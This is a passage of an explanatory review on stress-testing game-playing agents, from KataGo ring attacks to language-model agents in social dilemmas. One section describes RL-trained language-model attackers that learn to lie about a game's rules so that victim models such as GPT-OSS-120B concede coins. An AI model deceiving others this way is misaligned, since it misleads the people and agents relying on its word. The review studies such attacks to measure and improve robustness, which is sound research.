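| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
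| Vision transformer | Captures a ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defence learned to beat each attacker it had trained against, usually more than 95% of the time with moderate search. But the separately trained attacker found another way to capture a ring, using less than 5% of the victim's compute. These variations look much alike to a human, and a beginner can learn to defend against all of them.

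The defences helped somewhat. When the victim searched 4,096 positions per move instead of 512, the separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4%. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the work, adds that new attacks needed more computation than attacks on an undefended KataGo. However, all the defended programs still make blunders that humans would avoid.

The transformer result suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that only plays its equals may never have to evaluate these rings correctly. Melting Pot's self-play policies may have a similar problem, but the Go results don't prove it, because Go has two players with opposed interests and the victims were trained for a very different task.

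### Which opponent is the worst one in a mixed-motive game?

In a zero-sum game, an opponent that maximises its own reward also minimises the victim's. These two goals differ once players share some interests. The next table shows the victim's payoff in a single encounter, using the Chicken payoffs from Melting Pot 2.0 (R = 3, S = 2, T = 5 and P = 0).

| Victim | Opponent maximises its own reward | Opponent minimises the victim's reward |
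|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Opponent defects, victim gets 2 | Opponent defects, victim gets 2 |
| Always defects | Opponent cooperates, victim gets 5 | Opponent defects, victim gets 0 |

A policy that always defects looks strong against a selfish opponent, which gives way to avoid a payoff of zero, but a spiteful opponent will accept zero to lower the policy's payoff. Selfish opponents are therefore suited to testing a policy against rivals that maximize their own score, and spiteful opponents to testing it against saboteurs.

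Exploitability also lacks its usual baseline in cooperative tasks. The value of a zero-sum game is a fair baseline because an optimal policy can guarantee it against any opponent. But when agents must cooperate, a partner that refuses to help can make a good result impossible. Gleave and colleagues restricted their study to zero-sum games because even the best policy may be exploitable in collaborative ones such as driving.

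Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, describe the problem of self-sabotage, in which an attacker lowers its own reward to lower the other player's. Suppose two players earn 1 point each if their choices match and 0 if they don't, but one of them also has a third choice that makes both lose a point. An attacker trained to minimise the other player's reward always takes the third choice. The victim can't improve its reward by choosing differently, so it learns nothing about coordinating. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the attacker's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out the third choice and leaves only mismatches that the victim could have avoided.

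They applied the method to a policy for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The policy scored 240 in self-play and 4.6 with the attacker. It had learned a convention in which both cooks move clockwise around the kitchen, but the attacker moved counterclockwise. The attacker would have worked well with a cook that also moved counterclockwise, so the low score reflects incompatible conventions more than hostility.

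In a game where two players earn points for collecting coins of the same colour, a self-play policy averaged a return of 0.98 in training. An unrestricted attacker reduced this to 0 by collecting no coins, a loss the policy could not have avoided. A restricted attacker that minimised the policy's reward only reduced it to 0.96. Another restricted attacker looked for behaviour that a different partner could handle but the policy could not. It reduced the return to 0.16, exposing a weakness that training could fix and that the other two attackers had missed.

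The restriction can also exclude real dangers, because a player that wants the group to fail, or that gives up reward out of spite, may not be playing a best response to anyone. Whether to exclude self-sabotage depends on which opponents the developer expects.

### Opponents that influence what the victim learns

An opponent can also do harm, or good, by changing how another agent learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, developed a learning rule for this, called LOLA. Suppose that the parameters θ₁ and θ₂ determine the policies of two players, and that V₁ and V₂ are their expected returns. An ordinary learner changes θ₂ in the direction that increases its own return:

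Δθ₂ = η · ∇_θ₂ V₂(θ₁, θ₂),

where η sets the size of the step and ∇_θ₂ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. Player 1 could simply raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the other policy as fixed. A LOLA agent instead raises its return after the other player's next step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇_θ₂ V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

Player 2's parameter update, Δθ₂, depends on player 1's parameters, θ₁, so player 1 can change what player 2 learns. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, player 1 can reward cooperation with cooperation, so that player 2's return improves when player 2 cooperates more.

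Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. The table shows the average payoff per round.

| Pair | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and an ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 |

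The ordinary learner earns more with the LOLA agent than it would with another ordinary learner, so it benefits from the LOLA agent's influence. The LOLA agent still earns more than the ordinary learner. Comparing the two players' payoffs therefore makes the LOLA agent look exploitative, while comparing each player's payoff with what it would otherwise earn does not.

These agents knew each other's parameters and could calculate their returns exactly. In a version of Coins, LOLA agents that learned from sampled games took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they also had to infer the other agent's policy from its behaviour. A more elaborate form of LOLA gained nothing by trying to exploit the basic form, but Foerster and colleagues left for future work the question of whether attackers that search more widely could exploit it.

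A Melting Pot scenario cannot reveal this kind of influence because the focal policies stop learning before the scenario starts, which makes η zero and removes the extra term. A test would have to let the policy keep learning beside the influencing opponent for a fixed number of episodes, then freeze it and run the original scenarios again. Comparing the scores from before and after would show whether the policy had lost a defence. In Territory, for example, an opponent could in principle stay peaceful until its neighbours stopped guarding their walls, then attack.

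### When a teammate turns against the group

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies cooperative teams in which one member may malfunction or be controlled by an attacker. In computing, a "Byzantine" component is a faulty one that may do anything. Each agent has a hidden type, 0 for loyal and 1 for Byzantine, which stays fixed throughout an episode. The attacker's policy replaces the actions of a Byzantine agent. At most one agent is Byzantine in each episode, and the others don't know which.

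The researchers freeze the team's policies and train an attacker in place of each member in turn. The attacker minimises the team's reward without restriction, because the threat being tested is a member sabotaging its own team.

Earlier methods chose one policy that did well on average over all the types a teammate might have. Li and colleagues let each agent update its belief about the others' types as it watches them act. In an invented example, relying on a teammate earns 10 points if it is loyal and 0 if it has turned, while working alone earns 6. If the chance that it has turned is one in four, relying on it earns 7.5 on average and is the better choice. If the teammate then does something five times as likely from a turned agent as from a loyal one, the probability that it has turned rises to 0.625. Relying on it now earns only 3.75 on average, so the agent should work alone.

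The researchers tested their method in a small matrix game, a food-gathering game and a StarCraft battle, using five training runs and attacking every team member. In StarCraft, four units fight three enemies, so the fight is still three against three when one unit turns against its team. Turned units often did damage just by moving. In a team trained with an older method, one walked away from the battle and drew two teammates after it, leaving the last to face three enemies. In another team, a turned unit advanced and two damaged teammates fell back, as they might if an ally were coming to cover them. This left a weaker unit exposed.

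Teams trained with the new method kept fighting together and did about as well as teams that were told who had turned. Across a range of attacks, including random teammates and distorted observations, they earned about 6% more than the alternatives in the first two games and 25% more in StarCraft. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest, because it applies only as time goes to infinity and beliefs settle on the truth, and a short battle may end before then. Li and colleagues leave teams with several turned members to later work.

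Melting Pot's free riders in Clean Up are a milder threat, since they leave the cleaning to others but do not try to make the group fail. A cooperative group that copes with them might still collapse if one of its own cleaners started working against the group.

### Why fixed populations are still useful

A fixed population gives every policy the same test, but a result against a trained attacker also depends on how well the attacker was trained. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of training, three of the intermediate victims looked unusually robust because their attackers did poorly. The final attacker beat all three, and the researchers concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

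Giving every policy an attacker with the same settings doesn't solve the problem. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment with six defended agents and 432 versions of one attack, each with different settings. The settings that worked best against one agent often failed against another. The researchers then used 2,328 attackers from three methods on each agent they evaluated. These attacks distort what an agent observes instead of controlling another player, but an attacker that learns to play could be just as sensitive to its settings.

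The time and computing needed for these tests vary widely. Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker in hours, while the attacking side of the nine-round Go defence used 18 times as much computing as the defending side. Once the bots exist, a Melting Pot scenario only requires running episodes. Some methods don't train an attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a 2025 thesis, describes MADRID, which searches for a varied set of game situations in which a fixed policy does badly.

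Fixed bots can also resemble the players a policy is likely to meet. An aggressor that learned to fight for walls in Territory could plausibly stand in for another developer's agent, but few opponents would lie on the ground in exactly the position that makes a runner fall. Even so, an attack that few opponents would try can work against other policies. The ring attack won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had never trained against, and people have since played it themselves against several others.

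A developer can combine both kinds of test by first comparing policies on fixed scenarios, then training attackers against the best ones, with the same computing budget, several learning algorithms and several training runs for each policy. The report should include the budget and the failed attacks, because a finding that no attacker succeeded is hard to interpret without them. Successful attackers can join the background population for later comparisons. But a policy that beats them may have learned to beat only those opponents, as KataGo did, so each new version needs to be tested against newly trained attackers.

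## Tests in which the agents are language models

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to continue a given passage. To have one play a game, a researcher writes a prompt that describes the situation and asks for an action, then passes the reply to the game's program.

When the agents are language models, the substrate can consist of written descriptions instead of a coloured map. A policy is the model together with its prompt and any code that stores notes or does arithmetic for it. A designer can make a bot by writing a role into the prompt, without a pseudoreward or a billion training steps, but the model may not behave as the prompt describes.

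Keeping the test out of the training data is also harder. A language model has probably read explanations of the Prisoner's Dilemma and accounts of Axelrod's tournaments, so a model that plays tit for tat may be repeating what it has read. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) therefore removed the game's name from their prompts and called the two moves A and B. But they kept the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which a model might still recognise.

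### A greedy newcomer and a contest in prose

GovSim (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this kind. Groups of language-model agents share a resource that they can use up, and *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often do. Piatti and colleagues also tested a group with a greedy newcomer, which resembles a resident-mode scenario with one over-harvester. The newcomer is selfish rather than aggressive. Its own harvesting also lowers the stock, so a smaller stock doesn't prove that the group responded badly.

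The successor to the Melting Pot contest took place later that year on Concordia, a platform where agents write in ordinary language what they want to do. A program called the game master decides what happens and tells each agent what it observes. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe the five substrates:

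- In Pub Coordination, friends with different favourites try to end up in the same pub, which may turn out to be closed.
- In Haggling, merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- In State Formation, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers gain if enough of them strike, but each earns wages by working while the others strike.
- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt.

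Every submitted agent ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the code around it. Twenty-five teams entered the final evaluation, which used 14 held-out scenarios in resident and visitor modes. Smith and colleagues rescaled each score using the theoretical minimum and maximum. This avoids Melting Pot's problem with weak exploiters, though the theoretical maximum may be unattainable with a given set of co-players.

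The average score was 0.426, and only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The lowest-scoring agents were particularly weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, the skill closest to defending a group against defectors. However, both substrates that the organisers labelled as requiring this skill also required persuasion and calculation, so the three skills are hard to separate in the data.

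The background characters behaved in common human ways, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. In the development phase, all of them were inclined to cooperate. The organisers added uncooperative characters to some of the final scenarios, but the average of 0.426 includes scenarios with and without them, so it doesn't measure resistance to defectors. The organisers also aimed to reward agents for finding mutual gains, so an agent could do well overall without much ability to defend itself.

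It is unclear how capable the uncooperative characters were. Agents built on Gemma 2 sometimes lost track of their goals, produced meaningless output or said one thing and did another. If the background characters ran on the same model, they may have had similar lapses, and any defectors that failed to defect would have made the test easier.

The ranking also depended on the opponents. The organisers used Elo ratings, which rank agents by how often they outscore one another. The agent rated highest in the first stage came last of six when the leading entries played together, below the rational agent. The eventual winner had been fourth in the first stage. Several teams reported much lower scores in the final than in development, which suggests that their agents had overfitted to the public scenarios.

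### Games whose rules change

OpenSocialJax, by Guo and colleagues, adds random maps and hidden rules to Clean Up and Commons Harvest, which reduces the advantage of having read about the games. An agent receives a text description of the 11-by-11 grid of squares it can see and a record of its own experience, then replies with one action.

In OpenCleanup, agents have to discover which pairs of tools clean which kind of waste. There are 16 ordered pairs, and the program assigns a different effect to each of seven, which allows 16!/9! = 57,657,600 arrangements. In OpenHarvest, the value of an apple and the speed of its regrowth depend on its colour and ripeness. For each of the five colours, the three stages of ripeness can be ordered in 6 ways by value and 6 ways by regrowth speed, which allows 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 sets of rules.

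Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules, and keep a short list of written lessons between trials. Unlike Melting Pot's fixed bots, every co-player can change its behaviour from one trial to the next.

The prompts describe the social problem. The OpenHarvest prompt states that a patch eaten bare will produce nothing for the rest of the trial, and the OpenCleanup prompt states that apples need a clean river. Melting Pot policies have to discover such facts by exploring. A language model still has to learn what each apple is worth, but if it recognises a commons dilemma, it can use what it learned about such dilemmas in training.

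The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and ran three episodes of each game per model. In the main tests, five copies of one model played together, and the researchers told each copy that only its own score counted.

In OpenHarvest, every team exhausted the orchard before the end of each trial. Claude Opus 5.5 kept it alive longest and averaged 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol and 8.3 to 9.3 for the other six models. Most of them barely beat a simple scripted policy that eats apples as soon as it can.

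Claude's lead came partly from cooperative restraint and partly from skill at harvesting. Dividing the returns by the average value of an apple gives about 16 apples per agent for Claude and about 14 per agent for each of the other models. Claude's agents also ate 72% of their apples at the most valuable stage, compared with 35% to 52% for the other models. After the second trial, Claude's agents became less patient, and most wrote in their notes that the others would strip the patches anyway.

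In OpenCleanup, the researchers measured how many agents shared the work with the formula 1/Σ s_i², where s_i is agent i's share of the cleaning. Five equal shares give 5, while one agent with 60% and four with 10% each give 2.5. The figure fell over the trials for nearly every model, which could mean either free-riding or a sensible division of labour. Total cleaning helps to distinguish the two. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept total cleaning high and maintained their returns. Teams of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less, which suggests free-riding.

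### One cooperative model among four others

The researchers then put one agent from each of five models in the same game. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The mixed group collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude's own return was far lower than in a team of its copies. The result would count as robust if measured by whether the river stayed clean, but not if measured by Claude's return.

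Continuing to clean may still have been Claude's best option. If the other agents would not have cleaned enough, stopping would have left Claude with no apples. To find out how much the group depended on Claude, researchers could replace it with an agent that refuses to clean and record what the others do.

In OpenHarvest, the mixed group exhausted the orchard as quickly as the weaker teams did, and Claude's return fell to their level. Claude wrote in its notes that apples left to regrow mostly went to others. This is the fear motive, and eating faster was a reasonable response if Claude had no way to protect the patches.

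Agents could try to protect them by zapping, which sends the target back to a starting point and stops it from acting for 12 steps. Claude wrote in one of its notes that hitting the worst over-harvester once or twice did not stop it. Each hit keeps the target from acting for only 3% of a 400-step trial, plus the time it takes to walk back, so Claude would have had to keep firing instead of eating.

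The co-players were instructed to be selfish, and some were also aggressive. In one prompt that the researchers reproduce, other copies of GPT-6 Sol had zapped an agent three times within the first 40 steps. The main results cover returns, cleaning and how long the orchard lasted, but they don't show how much of the damage came from attacks.

### Cooperators and defectors made by prompts

To check that the games are social dilemmas, Guo and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams using five agents, all running on GPT-6 Luna. They prompted cooperators to care about the whole group and to give up some of their own apples if that helped the others eat more. They prompted defectors to care only about their own score. They ran three episodes for each number of cooperators from zero to five, and agents didn't know one another's roles.

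In OpenHarvest, defectors earned more than cooperators however many others cooperated, so both fear and greed were present. OpenCleanup had greed but no fear. An agent earned more by defecting when four others cooperated, but more by cooperating when four others defected, because no apples grow until somebody cleans.

A policy that stops cooperating as soon as it meets defectors would therefore be mistaken in OpenCleanup if nobody else cleaned, but in OpenHarvest it would protect its own return. A benchmark that uses both games can show whether a model has learned to retaliate in general or retaliates depending on what that would achieve.

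These defectors were selfish rather than hostile. Their prompt didn't forbid cleaning or instruct them to hurt anyone, and it added little to the ordinary instruction that only an agent's own score counts. An agent following it correctly might clean when nobody else did. Such an agent is a plausible substitute for another self-interested agent, but a poor one for a committed free rider like those in Melting Pot.

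The diagrams show that the defectors were competent enough to profit from cooperators. But the cooperators had been told to make sacrifices, which accounts for part of the gap in returns. GPT-6 Luna was also only moderately good at harvesting. In the main test, it ate only 42% of its apples at the most valuable stage, and its return was close to that of the scripted greedy policy. A stronger model in the same role might strip the orchard faster, or it might wait in order to earn more.

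Before testing agents against a language model prompted to defect, a researcher could place the model among fixed cooperators and compare how much it lowers the cooperators' returns with the damage done by a scripted defector. The researcher could also check the logs for how often the model followed its role. If it had an independent 90% chance of defecting in each of ten rounds, it would defect in all ten only about 35% of the time. A focal agent facing it might then look forgiving or persuasive when the defector had just been inconsistent.

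Piche and colleagues found that prompted models can fail to play even simple roles in more complicated games. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to play tit for tat. It roughly followed that strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but did not cooperate reliably in two negotiation games. For their main tests, rather than prompting defectors, they wrote them in code for the two simpler games and trained them by reinforcement learning for the third, in which players have to communicate.

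### Training language models into and out of greed

One of those negotiation games, Trust-and-Split, involves ten coins and ten rounds. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points and the other values it at 1. Each sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If the requests p_a and p_b add up to more than ten, player a receives

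10 · p_a / (p_a + p_b)

coins. The players see each other's hands and requests before the next round.

If both players always ask for everything, each gets five coins and averages 27.5 points per round, earning 50 with the winning hand and 5 with the losing one. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to the player who values them more, each averages 50. So cooperation requires a player to take nothing in some rounds and trust the other to do the same later.

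Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with what they call naive multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which copies of a model play together and each copy is rewarded only for its own points. After training, every model earned roughly the payoff of mutual greed in all three games. The models had started out more cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so their earlier training on human text didn't prevent this outcome. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to report their hands honestly and then ask for all the coins.

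The researchers then adapted Advantage Alignment, the learning rule that encourages reciprocity and that Duque and colleagues had tried in Melting Pot. An action's advantage is how much better the outcome was than expected. If A_t is the learner's advantage in round t and B_t is the other player's, the rule replaces A_t with

A_t + βγ · B_t · Σ γ^(t−k) A_k,

where the sum covers all earlier rounds k, β sets the strength of the extra term and γ discounts older rounds.

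Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9 and there has been one earlier round. The learner takes an action with an advantage of 1 for itself and 3 for the other player. If the learner's earlier advantage was 2, the total is 1 + 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 5.86, and training makes the action more likely. If its earlier advantage was −2, the total is −3.86, and training makes the action less likely. Training thus encourages the learner to help a partner after things have gone well and to stop helping after they have gone badly.

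Piche and colleagues had to make two further changes for language models. Training a second network to predict returns is common but tends to be unstable with language models, so they instead ran several games from the same random starting conditions and compared each game's return with the average of the others. They also used a saved earlier version of the agent as the partner in about half of the games. The calculation requires both players' rewards during training, but the trained agent sees only what an ordinary player would see.

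Without the extra term, every training run in all three games produced greedy agents, and the return in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 2.96 to 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection. Each of the two other changes mattered mainly in one game. Removing the comparison between matched games lowered the return in Trust-and-Split from 41.3 to 27.0. In the other negotiation game, the return fell from 111.4 to 82.7, about what defectors earn together, when agents no longer trained with earlier versions as partners.

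The table gives the average points per round in Trust-and-Split for agents built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The cooperators were trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and the defectors were trained on their own.

| First player | Second player | First player's return | Second player's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Defector | Defector | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
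| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The defectors were clearly competent, since they took almost three times as many points as the cooperators they met. The best reply to a player that always asks for everything is to do the same, which earns 27.5 points. The Advantage Alignment agents scored within 1.3 points of that against defectors, so they lost very little. They also took more than their fair share from cooperators, and a test that counted only the focal return would score them higher for it.

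These averages cover eight training runs, and in two of them the agents became greedy. If those two earned 27.5 with copies of themselves, the other six averaged about 46. The greedy runs also make the group look slightly better at resisting defectors, because an agent that always asks for everything concedes nothing to them.

The method may also be sensitive to the choice of model. When the researchers tried the same settings on Olmo 3 7B Instruct, all three training runs broke down and the agents produced malformed text.

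### Attackers that learn to lie

Piche and colleagues also trained attackers against frozen models, as Gleave and colleagues had done with simulated robots. The attacker was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first victim was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, on a low reasoning setting. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the attacker began to earn more than its victim, and the gap widened.

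One of the attacker's methods was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that the victim should ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In the example the researchers show, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that the other player was lying. An attacker trained against GPT-5 nano, also on a low reasoning setting, found a similar trick after about 150 steps, though the researchers could afford only one run.

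A fixed set of honest but greedy bots would have missed this weakness. The defectors in the main test reported their hands truthfully, so a model could handle them and still be misled by a lie about the rules. However, the attackers maximised their own points, so the experiment tests for exploitation but not sabotage.

New attackers trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents ended up cooperating. Greedy play earned less reward because the victim stopped being generous after a greedy round. This is stronger evidence of robustness than the results in the table, since these attackers were trained to exploit the victim and failed. But they were all trained with the same learning method and started from the same model as the victim.

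GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano date from 2025 and might have done better with a higher reasoning setting. OpenSocialJax includes newer models but doesn't repeat the same test, because its agents can't send messages.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

Changing the rules of the game can also protect cooperators. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rules in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model was told to maximise its own points and played with every other model, three times per combination.

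In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which successful models gradually replaced unsuccessful ones.

| Rule added to the game | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their recent actions shown | 0.32 | Not calculated |
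| New partners, with their earlier partners' actions shown too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| A mediator that players can let act for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts that set payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without an added rule, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Given their instructions, this was usually the correct choice in a single round, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat a partner they were not told to exploit. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the other models exploited it without being given a hostile role. It scored −0.13, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected.

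The mediator succeeded because it can be set up to cooperate if everyone delegates to it and to defect otherwise, so a player that delegates in a Prisoner's Dilemma is never the only cooperator. The agents had to propose such mediators themselves and vote on them. Repetition protects players less, because a player that starts by cooperating can lose the first round.

With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored highest, at 1.14, and the version with reasoning scored 1.06. A score above 1 means that a model received more than its payoff from full cooperation, at least partly through payments from others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.56, which Tewolde and colleagues attribute to it sometimes being too generous. The average score with contracts therefore shows how much the group gained, but each model's score also depends on how well it bargains.

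Showing players' records was much less effective. Models defected against 80% to 100% of partners that had defected in the previous round, as a reciprocator would. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good reputation did little to help a player.

The near-perfect scores in the last column are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. The simulation removes models that do badly, including occasional defectors and models that others exploit, so the survivors mostly meet capable partners. It also includes only the six original models, so no new attacker can appear. The column with all models equally common is closer to a Melting Pot test, but even there no co-player had instructions to defect whatever the consequences.

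The five trials of OpenSocialJax give newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, a chance to reciprocate, but the models still did not save the orchard. This result may differ from CoopEval's because the agents knew which trial would be the last, whereas CoopEval's repeated games ended at random. It may also differ because withdrawing cooperation in a shared orchard punishes everyone, not just the defector as it does when players meet in pairs.
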